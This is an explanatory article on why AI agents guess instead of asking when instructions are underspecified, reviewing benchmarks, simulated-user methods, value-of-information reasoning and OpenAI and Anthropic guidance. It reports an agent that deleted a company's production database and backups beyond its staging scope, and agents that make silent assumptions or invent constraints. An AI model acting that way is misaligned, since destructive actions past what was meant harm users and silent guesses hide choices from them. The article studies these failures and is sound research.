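# Why AI agents guess instead of asking when instructions are underspecified

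## Underspecified instructions and the choices an agent has

An AI agent is a language model equipped with software that lets it act on a person's behalf, such as by running commands, editing files, browsing websites or sending messages. People instruct agents in ordinary language and often leave out details that the right result depends on. Agents have tended to fill those gaps with assumptions and carry on where a person would have asked. This tendency varies by model, and on some tests the best models of late 2026 do this far less than the best models of early 2026.

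A user might tell a coding agent to "remove the old logs from the server". Logs are files in which programs record what they have done. The instruction does not specify how old a log must be, whether to keep a copy, or whether to remove only the web server's logs or also the database's and the security records. A colleague who had looked after that server for a year would probably know, but the agent has only the instruction and whatever it can read on the machine. If it deletes everything older than 30 days and the user meant 90, two months of records are gone, and the system reports no error.

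In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 families of server and software-maintenance tasks. Some are worded this way, with references such as "the old one" that match several candidates. They also describe a real case from 2026 in which an agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS, which car-rental businesses relied on. The agent was reportedly working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of a live system. The user had meant only staging, but the instruction did not restrict the agent to it.

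### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory details

An instruction is underspecified when it lacks information needed to do the task as the user wants. Every instruction leaves something out, so the definition needs a threshold. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of coding agents, counts an instruction as underspecified when the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. By that standard, the log request is underspecified because it omits the cut-off age. It also omits the deletion command, but any competent choice of command will do.

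An ambiguous instruction can be read in two or more ways. "Old logs" could mean logs past a certain age or logs left by a previous version of the application. A contradictory instruction has requirements that cannot all be met. For example, a user may want everything older than 30 days deleted when a policy file on the same server requires records to be kept for a year.

Philosophers of language often separate ambiguity from underspecification. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people consider "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous if Jane has several sisters, but one can also hold that the sentence has a single meaning and leaves open which sister is coming. Vijayvargiya and colleagues draw a similar line between input that allows several interpretations and input that omits the key fact. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats both as forms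 of underspecification. This wider usage suits the study of agents, because an agent choosing between two readings also lacks the fact that would decide between them.

Huang and colleagues further sort gaps by what they concern: the goal (the result the user wants), the context (the files, systems and sources involved) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). The type of gap affects how the agent fails. In their October 2026 tests of five models from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 lines, unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Part of that drop comes from the test design, because the graders enforced rules that the agent had never seen. The same failure could still happen on the log server, where an agent that wasn't told to keep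 the security records could delete them and report success.

A blocker is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory piece of information without which an agent cannot do the task correctly. The term comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a test set from the company Scale AI with 1,131 blockers spread over 300 programming and database tasks. Of the blockers, 42% are missing values, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't say what duration counts as quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, like "countries in the Middle East", which different users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a database question about schools in northern California that then names schools in the south. The annotators chose this mix, so the percentages don't measure how often each kind occurs in practice.

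### Four ways to handle a gap

An agent that lacks a detail can look it up, ask the user, assume something and say so, or assume something silently.

An agent can look up a missing detail when the answer exists somewhere it can reach. For example, a configuration file on the server may set how long to keep each log. Vijayvargiya and colleagues separate details like this, such as which source file needs a change, from details about what the user expects the program to do. An agent can usually find the first kind in the code, but the second may exist only in the user's head, in which case a clarifying question is the only reliable way to get it. Questions take up the user's time and delay the work, so an agent that asks for something it could have looked up is over-asking.

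If the agent makes an assumption and tells the user, the user can correct it. For example, the agent might report that it treated logs older than 30 days as old and left the security records alone. This is often enough for a draft or a code change, because the user can read the note and have the work redone. For a deletion, the agent has to tell the user before it acts, or do something reversible instead, such as moving the files to an archive.

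When an agent makes a silent assumption, the user receives finished work with no sign that the agent chose anything. Many silent assumptions are correct, so the habit is hard to detect from results alone. An agent that guesses 90 days leaves the server in the same state as an agent that asks and is told "90 days". Trinh and colleagues criticize ordinary benchmarks for giving a lucky guess the same score as a question. Agents also sometimes refuse a task or put it off, and Ji and colleagues count those runs separately from runs in which the agent asks.

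### How a question reaches the user

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command or a file edit. The surrounding software, called the scaffold or harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. This also applies to whether an agent asks questions, because the model can ask the user something only if the scaffold provides a way to do so.

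The simplest way for an agent to ask is to end its chat turn with a question in plain text, and work stops until the user replies. Some scaffolds add a question tool, which the model calls in the middle of a task as it would call a file-editing tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one named AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, calling it pauses the run until the user answers. Each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and the application can also let the user type their own answer.

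Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes two failed attempts that its engineers made before they built a dedicated tool for asking users questions. Plain-text questions worked but took users too long to answer. The engineers first had the model attach questions to the plan it submits before starting work, but producing a plan and questions about it at the same time confused the model. They then told the model to write its questions in a fixed text format, but it often added sentences or dropped options. The dedicated tool was more reliable.

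Subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a job, cannot use the AskUserQuestion tool. Claude also lacks the tool when a developer gives it a restricted list of tools and forgets to include this one. In these cases, a silent assumption may be due to the scaffold as much as to the model.

Asking for permission is different from asking for clarification. Many scaffolds ask the user to approve a risky command before it runs, but the prompt shows the command without the reasoning behind it. A user who approves a deletion may not notice the number 30 in the command. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts.

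### How researchers test the behaviour

Most experiments start from a complete task and remove details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues began with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from public Python projects that human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each report as a short summary of the general problem, without the details needed to solve it. Then they ran each coding agent in three settings.

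| Setting | What the agent receives | Can it ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information | The complete report | No |
| No-interaction | The summary | No |
| Interaction | The summary | Yes, and the user has the complete report |

*F*, *N* and *I* are the agent's success rates with full information, with details withheld, and with details withheld but questions allowed. The difference *F* − *N* is the loss caused by the missing details, and *I* − *N* is the amount recovered by asking, so the share of the loss recovered is (*I* − *N*) / (*F* − *N*). If an agent solves 60% of tasks with full information, 30% with details withheld and 45% when it can ask, it has recovered half the loss. Vijayvargiya and colleagues mostly report the simpler ratio *I* / *F*, which is 75% in this example. It is higher because it also counts tasks that the agent would have solved without asking.

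Experiments differ in how strongly they direct the agent to ask questions. In the main experiment of *Ambig-SWE*, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back details and instructed it to ask for them, so the results measure how well an agent uses answers. Trinh and colleagues gave the agent a question tool and let it decide whether to ask, so their results also depend on whether it notices that details are missing.

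For coding tasks, the usual measure of success is the resolve rate, the share of tasks for which the agent's code passes the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the code must fix the failing tests without breaking any that passed before. Trinh and colleagues report pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three runs. This measure is generous, because an agent with a 75% chance of success on each independent run solves a task at least once in three runs 98% of the time, but all three times only 42% of the time. It is especially generous to agents that guess, because they can try a different cut-off age in each run, while the server's owner gets only one deletion. To limit this, Trinh and colleagues accepted only blockers whose answers an agent could not find by search or luck. They also required that reference models solve no more than 5% of runs without the question tool,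 and that at least one model solve about 90% once it had all the answers.

*Ambig-SWE* guards against this less well. Its summaries leave out code snippets and error messages that people tend to include even in vaguer reports, so the gaps are probably larger than in everyday use, though a strong model can sometimes reconstruct the missing facts from the code or its training. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators read 100 chat requests from which the researchers had removed details, and each judged whether an assistant should ask before answering. Both chose to ask on at least 96% of them. Qwen3.5-27B, with no prompt to ask, did so on about 2%. However, the annotators saw the complete request beside the vague one, so they knew exactly what was missing. The comparison shows that the gaps are real, but it is weaker evidence of how often a person would notice them unaided.

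### Simulated users

An interaction setting needs someone to answer the agent's questions, and human volunteers are too slow and costly for thousands of runs. Researchers instead use a simulated user, a language model that is given the complete instruction. In *Ambig-SWE*, GPT-4o played the person who had filed the report. It could draw only on that report, some discussion among the developers and the names of the files to change. If these did not contain the answer, it had to reply that it did not have the information.

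Free-form replies add noise because the same question can get a more complete answer in one run than in another. Trinh and colleagues removed most of this noise by having their simulated user, a fixed copy of Llama-3.3-70B, only judge whether a question targets one of the registered blockers. If it does, the agent receives a prewritten answer. Otherwise, it receives the words "irrelevant question". Huang and colleagues used no replies. Whenever an agent asked for clarification, they replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result under full information. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question restores every missing detail.

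The choice of simulator can change a result. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested chat assistants on simulated users with different personalities, including a terse planner. GPT-6 Luna mentioned 8.6% of the planner's assigned needs when it played the role, while GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned 67.1%. Switching from Luna to Sol also lowered the score of the assistant being tested, Claude Opus 5.5, by 14.8 points. The Sol results come from a single run with one assistant, so their exact size means little. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people, who also reply in other ways that simulators miss.

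### How common underspecified requests are

Real requests to coding agents contain much less detail than benchmark tasks. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined the opening requests of 718 real sessions between developers and coding agents in *RealSWE*. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of tasks in two standard benchmarks. When the researchers shortened benchmark tasks to match the real requests, the resolve rates of seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, a modest drop given how much text was removed. An agent can often find the missing details in the code, so a short request is not always underspecified.

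People who use research agents add a lot of information to their queries as they go. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) followed three junior researchers for two weeks and compared the first and final versions of 203 queries. In 176 of them, the final version included information missing from the first, most often about the scope of the search. The researchers may have learned some of it from the agent's early answers, in which case the agent couldn't have gotten it by asking at the start.

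The largest body of evidence concerns chat. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from 25 April to 9 May 2026. On a six-point scale of how precisely users phrased their requests, the most common score was 2, a general direction without precision. The researchers found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations, and traced it to these sources:

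| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| Vague request that the model then misinterpreted | 42.0% |
| Model alone (for example, limited ability or invented facts) | 38.6% |
| Vague request alone | 18.8% |
| Hostile intent by the user | 0.6% |

Vague requests played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or about 30% of all conversations. In the largest group, the user left something out and the model filled it in wrongly, which a well-placed question could prevent.

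These numbers are less reliable than the sample size suggests. A language model assigned the labels, and its instructions gave "underspecified prompt" as the first example of a cause. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. They had tuned each labelling prompt on ten public chats until the model's labels agreed with their own. The friction label also covers exchanges that ended well, including those where a misunderstanding led to a clearer request. The count misses any wrong assumption the user didn't notice.

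The Stanford data leave out Claude Code, where a wrong assumption can lead to a deleted file. Anthropic studied that product separately in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in this study, Claude Code stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. Agents in real use do ask questions, but counting the times they stopped to ask doesn't show how often they continued past a gap in their instructions without asking.

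## When a question is worth its cost

An agent can be right to fill a gap without asking. If the user would have given the answer the agent assumed, a question would have taken time and changed nothing. A fair standard therefore has to judge the agent by what it knew when it acted, whether or not its guess turned out to be right. Decision theorists have had such a standard since the 1960s, called the value of information, which is how much learning something before acting can be expected to improve the result. An agent should ask when the expected improvement over its best guess outweighs the burden of asking.

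### The rule applied to the old logs

Suppose the agent on the log server has narrowed "old" to two readings, 30 days and 90 days, and is 70% confident that the user means 90. If a right result scores 10 and a wrong one −5, guessing 90 days has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. If the agent asks and the user answers, the result is right and scores 10, which is 4.5 more than guessing. The agent should therefore ask as long as the penalty for interrupting the user is less than 4.5.

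| Confidence in the likelier reading | Value of a wrong result | Expected value of guessing | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 95% | −5 | 9.25 | 0.75 |
| 95% | −100 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

When an instruction has two possible readings, the value of the answer is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the gap between a right and a wrong result. So high confidence alone doesn't justify a guess. In the last row, the agent is 95% confident, but the question is worth more than it was at 70% confidence because a wrong deletion now means a loss of 100.

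An agent can also leave the logs alone, which scores 0. At 70% confidence and a possible loss of 100, guessing scores −23 on average, so leaving them alone is better. Asking is then worth 10, because the answer lets the agent get the right result and score 10 instead of 0. With these numbers, an agent that can't ask should delete the logs only if it is more than about 91% confident.

Asking is worth less when the action can be undone, because a wrong guess does less damage. Suppose the agent moves the logs to an archive, and restoring the ones it moved by mistake reduces the value of the result by 2. A wrong guess then still ends with a result worth 8, so at 70% confidence the question is now worth only 0.6. This holds only if somebody notices the mistake before the archive is gone.

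Uncertainty alone doesn't make a question worth asking either. If the server has no logs between 30 and 90 days old, both readings lead to the same deletion, so the answer has no value.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the rule for many possible readings and many possible questions. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it works out the best action after every possible answer and averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the largest positive result, and acts once no question has a positive result. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply a similar calculation to the missing details of tool calls.

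A simpler policy would be to ask whenever confidence is below some fixed level. Dong and colleagues compared the full calculation with simple policies like this one on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, in a guessing game where a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. The best simple policy was a 90% confidence threshold when the penalty per question was 0.01, a fixed five questions at 0.05, and no questions at 0.20. The full calculation beat every simple policy at the three lowest penalties but not at the two highest. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0.

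The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. In the same experiments, the models' confidence was reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diagnoses. On the log server, an agent that believes it is 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time would value the question at 0.75 instead of 4.5, so it would guess too often even if it followed the rule correctly.

### The case against asking

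People use agents to save themselves work, and answering questions adds some of it back. Reading and answering a question may take only a few seconds, but the delay can be much longer because a question tool such as the one in Claude Code pauses the run until the user replies. Even a trivial question can delay the run by an hour if the user is in a meeting.

Users often aren't watching while an agent runs. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. Eleven said they switched to other work while an agent ran, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. One said they missed the end of runs "all the time", even while watching for it. The interviewees also disliked the idea of software that demanded their attention during a wait,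 but they were talking about suggestions for using the time. They might be more patient with a question that the agent needs answered.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. A user who wants the old logs deleted may never have thought about a cut-off age, and may pick one at random or tell the agent to decide. If there is only an even chance of a usable answer, the question's value falls from 4.5 to 2.25, but the interruption is just as disruptive. One interviewee without a technical background could not judge what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it". Asking that person about database settings would not help much.

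The burden also grows with the number of agents. Someone who starts ten agents in the evening comes back to thirty questions and ten unfinished jobs if each agent asks three questions. Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome and acknowledge that this simplifies how people experience effort. They also warn that frequent questions can reduce a user's trust, and that users reveal private information, such as medical symptoms, in answering some of them.

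Under the rule, all of these points count against asking, and they often justify guessing when a detail is minor or easily corrected. They matter much less when a mistake would do serious harm. The company in the PocketOS case would presumably have accepted an hour's delay to keep its production database. Timing also matters, since a question is far less disruptive while the user is still at the keyboard than at midnight.

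### Cheaper ways to handle a gap

Before asking, an agent can look for evidence itself. If it finds a configuration file that keeps logs for 90 days, its confidence might rise from 70% to 95%, which would lower the value of a question from 4.5 to 0.75 without taking any of the user's time. But the file is evidence about the server and only indirect evidence about the user, who may want the logs removed because 90 days is too long.

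Stating an assumption also disrupts the user less than asking a question, because the user only has to read a line and the agent keeps working. But the user still has to notice that line, and a long report with forty assumptions may get no more attention than one with none.

Seeing an agent's choices also seems to affect how much work people give it. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who use agents for long tasks, every participant described delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions served their research question, and less when they could not. One spoke of "forks in the road" where the agent could have made five different decisions and picked one as a matter of taste. Another reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it laid out its options with reasons. A participant also became less willing to hand over long tasks after hidden decisions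 had caused him trouble. These are self-reports, but they suggest that showing decisions can lead people to give agents more autonomy.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a browser extension that shows such decisions without stopping the agent. It adds a second chat beside the agent's own. A separate model reads the agent's reasoning and code as they appear and lists choices that the user's prompt did not specify. In their example, a user asks for a web app for planning potluck dinners, and the list includes the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes per guest. Clicking on that item brings up the code. Sidecar cannot change the agent's work, but the user can draft a correction in it and send it to the main chat. In an early version, cards popped up while the user waited and vanished if ignored. This drew too much attention, so the team switched to a fixed panel in which only the text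 changes.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Each did one task with it and one without, spending about 15 minutes on each. The task descriptions were deliberately underspecified. Half of the participants built small web tools with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and half made short videos with Veo 3.1.

| During waits | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
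| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |

Participants felt more involved in the agent's work and noticed decisions that they had never specified and would otherwise have found only in the finished product. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. The comparison version lacked the whole panel, so the study can't separate the effect of the decision list from that of having a second chat for exploring ideas. Time spent on the page is also an indirect measure, since a person can watch an agent closely and still miss a wrong assumption. The list shows a choice only after the agent has made it, which is early enough to change a formula in a prototype but too late to stop the agent from deleting files.

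### Remembering what the user meant last time

If a user has already explained that "old" means 90 days, the agent shouldn't have to ask again next month. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reuse such answers. In one example, a user asks to "normalize" a feature in a dataset, which could mean rescaling its values to a fixed range or expressing them as distances from the average. A colleague would remember which one this user always wants.

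One study used short programming tasks from HumanEval, a standard test set, and had simulated users phrase them vaguely. Each user always left out the same kinds of information and meant the same thing by it. The models saw five finished sessions with a user, then a new vague request from that user, and had up to eight turns to ask questions or submit code. Across 12 models, the history raised the share of tasks solved within eight turns by 6.8 percentage points and the share solved in the first reply by 15.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, going from 24.3% to 60.3% on first replies. The main benefit was fewer rounds of clarification, since the models could eventually solve most of the tasks without the history.

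Much of this gain did not come from knowing the user. For three of the models, Xu and colleagues replaced the user's history with five sessions from other people. The table gives the share of tasks solved in the first reply.

| History the model received | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Five sessions with other users | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
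| Five sessions with the same user | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| Same user, after a check by a second model | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.5 gained almost 29 points from the user's own history, but it gained nearly 27 from other users' sessions alone, so it seems to have learned mainly the common patterns in these tasks and conversations. GLM-5.2 gained 12 points more from the user's own history than from other users' sessions, which is better evidence that it remembered the individual. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained little from either.

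The last row comes from adding a step in which a second model first checks whether the history settles the new request. If it does, the second model identifies the most useful earlier session. If not, it lists what remains unclear so that the assistant can ask. Two general-purpose memory systems, mem0 and A-mem, did worse than the plain history for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Real users would probably be harder to learn from, because they change their minds and use the same word to mean different things in different projects.

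Storing a user's preference doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In 32 long transcripts of work with coding agents, *TellOnce* (2026) found 142 cases in which a user's correction could be matched with agent behaviour that violated it. An agent can retrieve the right correction, put it in the model's context, and still produce work that violates it.

Many agents in research have no such memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that five of them, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, treat each task as independent. Five agents built for interactive use, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, keep information between sessions. Gemini CLI, for instance, can add notes to a file that it reloads in later sessions. An agent without memory has to guess or ask where a product with a long record of the same user might already know the answer.

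### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) used the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI told its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

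OpenAI published a reorganized Model Spec on 29 October 2026 because, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The new text also limits guessing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". By his account, a model should cover the different readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

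A new part of the Spec covers memory and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German summary, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive or when an action is costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. This matches the value-of-information rule, since changed details make fraud more likely and a payment to a thief is hard to recover. The Spec also covers the kind of memory that Xu and colleagues tested. A model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

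Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The bank details example is arguably one of these, because few people would want that payment to go through unchecked. A missing cut-off age for logs is a harder case. KIberblick notes that OpenAI says its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the document is evidence of what the company wants, not of what its models do.

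In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude should try to avoid losing time to waiting on long autonomous tasks. Claude can find a way to put a question to a person while it continues other work, or make clear, reversible choices. Anthropic also wants Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

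## Whether agents notice missing details at the start

An agent can decide whether a question is worth asking only if it notices that a detail is missing. In the log server example, an agent that thinks "old" is clear enough won't consider whether it means 30 days or 90. A fair test of whether agents notice missing details needs complete instructions as well as incomplete ones, because otherwise an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score.

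### Telling complete reports from shortened ones

*Ambig-SWE*, a Carnegie Mellon University study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested whether coding agents notice missing details at the start. Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either an original problem report or a version shortened by GPT-4o, and recorded whether the agent asked the user anything in its first three turns.

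The researchers repeated the test with three prompts. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask short, targeted questions if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead. The moderate prompt told it to check for missing information first and to skip questions only when "absolutely sure" that the details were complete. The strong prompt said that success depended on having all the relevant details and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

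The false positive rate is the share of complete reports on which the agent asked a needless question. The false negative rate is the share of shortened reports on which it asked nothing. Accuracy is the share of all reports on which it made neither error. With equal numbers of complete and shortened reports, accuracy is 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2.

Chance accuracy is 50%. An agent that never asks is right about every complete report and wrong about every shortened one, and the reverse is true of an agent that always asks. An agent that asks at random on 30% of reports has a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 70%, so its accuracy is also 50%. To do better, an agent must ask more often about shortened reports than about complete ones.

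Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed in brackets by the false positive and false negative rates.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% (8%, 44%) | 74% (10%, 42%) | 89% (3%, 18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% (0%, 81%) | 84% (24%, 9%) | 76% (36%, 10%) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% (0%, 97%) | 57% (2%, 90%) | 63% (6%, 66%) |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% (30%, 31%) | 57% (8%, 83%) | 51% (4%, 94%) |
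| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (46%, 57%) | 47% (95%, 9%) | 52% (93%, 6%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best. Under the strong prompt, it asked more and was also better at telling incomplete reports from complete ones, missing fewer gaps and asking fewer needless questions. Under the two stronger prompts, Llama 3.1 70B asked about more than 90% of both kinds of report, and its accuracy stayed at chance because it couldn't tell them apart. Deepseek-v2 asked less the more the prompt encouraged asking, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues call counterintuitive and do not explain.

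Qwen 3 Coder never asked a clarifying question under any prompt, although it performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, so coding skill evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will ask.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates describe an earlier generation. The rates also don't show how the models behave without encouragement to ask, since even the neutral prompt invites questions. When the prompt didn't mention asking, the models almost never asked. The three-turn limit may also penalize agents that explore the code before asking, as the Claude Sonnet models tended to do in another part of the study. An agent that asks its first question in turn five counts here as having missed the gap.

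### Whether shortened reports exaggerate the problem

One objection to this experiment is that few people write like GPT-4o's summaries. On average, a summary kept about 18% of the original report's words and less than 9% of its named entities.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the summaries with real reports that human reviewers of SWE-bench had marked as underspecified. The real reports more often contained concrete technical details, steps for reproducing the bug, links and half-finished sentences. One report about the web framework Django names the functions and the command-line flag involved. But some real reports have as little detail as the summaries. One about the mathematics library SymPy contains little more than a request for ASCII printing of singularity functions.

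The larger gaps in the summaries should make missing details easier to notice. An agent that doesn't react when nearly all the detail is gone would probably also overlook a single missing value. But the summaries are also shorter and vaguer than the originals, so an agent could score well by reacting to style alone. Claude Sonnet 4's 89% may therefore overstate how well it would do with a long, precise report that lacks one number.

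Vijayvargiya and colleagues left the naturally vague reports out of their agent runs because no complete versions exist for comparison. That is a good reason to exclude them from an experiment on how much answers help, but a test of whether agents notice missing details needs only the reviewers' labels, so it could have included them.

Machine-shortened requests can closely resemble the vague ones people write. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* used its method to shorten the final queries of the three researchers it followed, then paired the results with the vague queries those researchers had first typed. When asked to pick out the machine-written query in each pair, GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

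### Noticing a gap and staying silent

When an agent in *Ambig-SWE* asked nothing about a shortened report, it may have overlooked the gap or noticed it and carried on. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to tell these two cases apart using factual questions. They took 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from an existing dataset. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, first answered the questions and then, in a separate task, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

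When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, they almost always did so without seeking clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask. An agent may also become less likely to ask after reading a server's files and finding a plausible cut-off age in one of them.

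However, the models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than the paper's title suggests. Many also labeled clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a bias toward that label. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones, an average little better than chance. The instructions for the answering task also called for direct answers, which discourages questions. The gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it is real, but we can't tell from these figures how large it would be in an agent free to choose whether to ask.

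Newer research agents also show few signs of noticing missing details. In October 2026, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, on shortened queries. The prompts did not hint that anything was missing. A language model then read each agent's reasoning and answer and classified whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no awareness of a gap. Showing no awareness was the most common result for all three agents. When they did recognize a gap, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking.

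Runs with a stated assumption lost more answer quality than unaware runs in three of four conditions. The agents may have noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill and overlooked many that were small enough for a reasonable guess, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

### Agents with instructions to ask

In another group of tests, researchers tell the model to ask when a request is unclear and check whether it asks the right question. For *HumanEvalComm*, an early test of this kind, Wu and Fard (2024) reworded short programming problems, for example by changing "incremented by 1" to "incremented by a number". The prompt allowed either code or questions, and more than 60% of responses were code.

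Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, built a larger test from 750 programming problems. GPT-4o rewrote each problem in three ways:

| What changed | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Goal removed | Return the sum of all even numbers in a list | Write a function to "process" a list of integers |
| Requirement removed | Find the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string | Find a palindrome using the given string |
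| Precise term replaced | Sort a list by the "id" key | "Organize" a list based on the "id" |

Three software engineers reviewed the results, and the team discarded or rewrote about 12% of them. Two experts then rated the naturalness of 50 rewritten tasks mixed with real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, without knowing which were which. The rewritten tasks averaged 4.12 out of 5, and the Stack Overflow questions averaged 4.25. However, Stack Overflow users write for strangers, so their questions may differ from what people type to an agent.

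Li and colleagues told every agent to ask about unclear instructions rather than guess. They scored the first reply on its own, then ran conversations of up to five turns with a scripted user that gave a stored answer whenever a question matched the right keywords. The table shows six of the eleven agents they tested, most built on models from 2025.

| Agent | Key points of the user's intent covered in first reply | Missing requirements asked about in first reply | Missing requirements recovered in conversation |
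|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 87% | 66% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 85% | 63% | 93% |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 84% | 56% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 86% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 83% | 59% | 40% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 82% | 54% | 39% |

The agents' first replies look good and differ little, but their conversations differ much more. GPT-5-Coder tended to ask several questions in one turn, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail, waited, and only later found that it needed another. For every agent, the conversations covered fewer key points of the user's intent than the first replies did, even though the conversation score counts questions from all turns. The two settings were probably scored differently, so it is safer to compare agents within a column than across columns.

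Li and colleagues also describe three ways in which agents failed on vague terms:

- **Silent assumption.** CodeLlama-70B, told to "organize" a list, sorted it in ascending order without asking. This was the most common failure in first replies.
- **Generic question.** The agent asks something like "Can you provide more details?" without naming the detail it needs. The scripted user has no useful answer to this, and a real user might not know what to add either.
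- **Invented constraint.** The agent makes up a requirement of its own, such as "I will assume the data is sorted". A user who sees that sentence can still correct it.

*ClarEval* contains only tasks with missing details, so it can't detect needless questions. An agent that asked questions on every task, as Llama 3.1 70B nearly did in *Ambig-SWE*, could do well on it.

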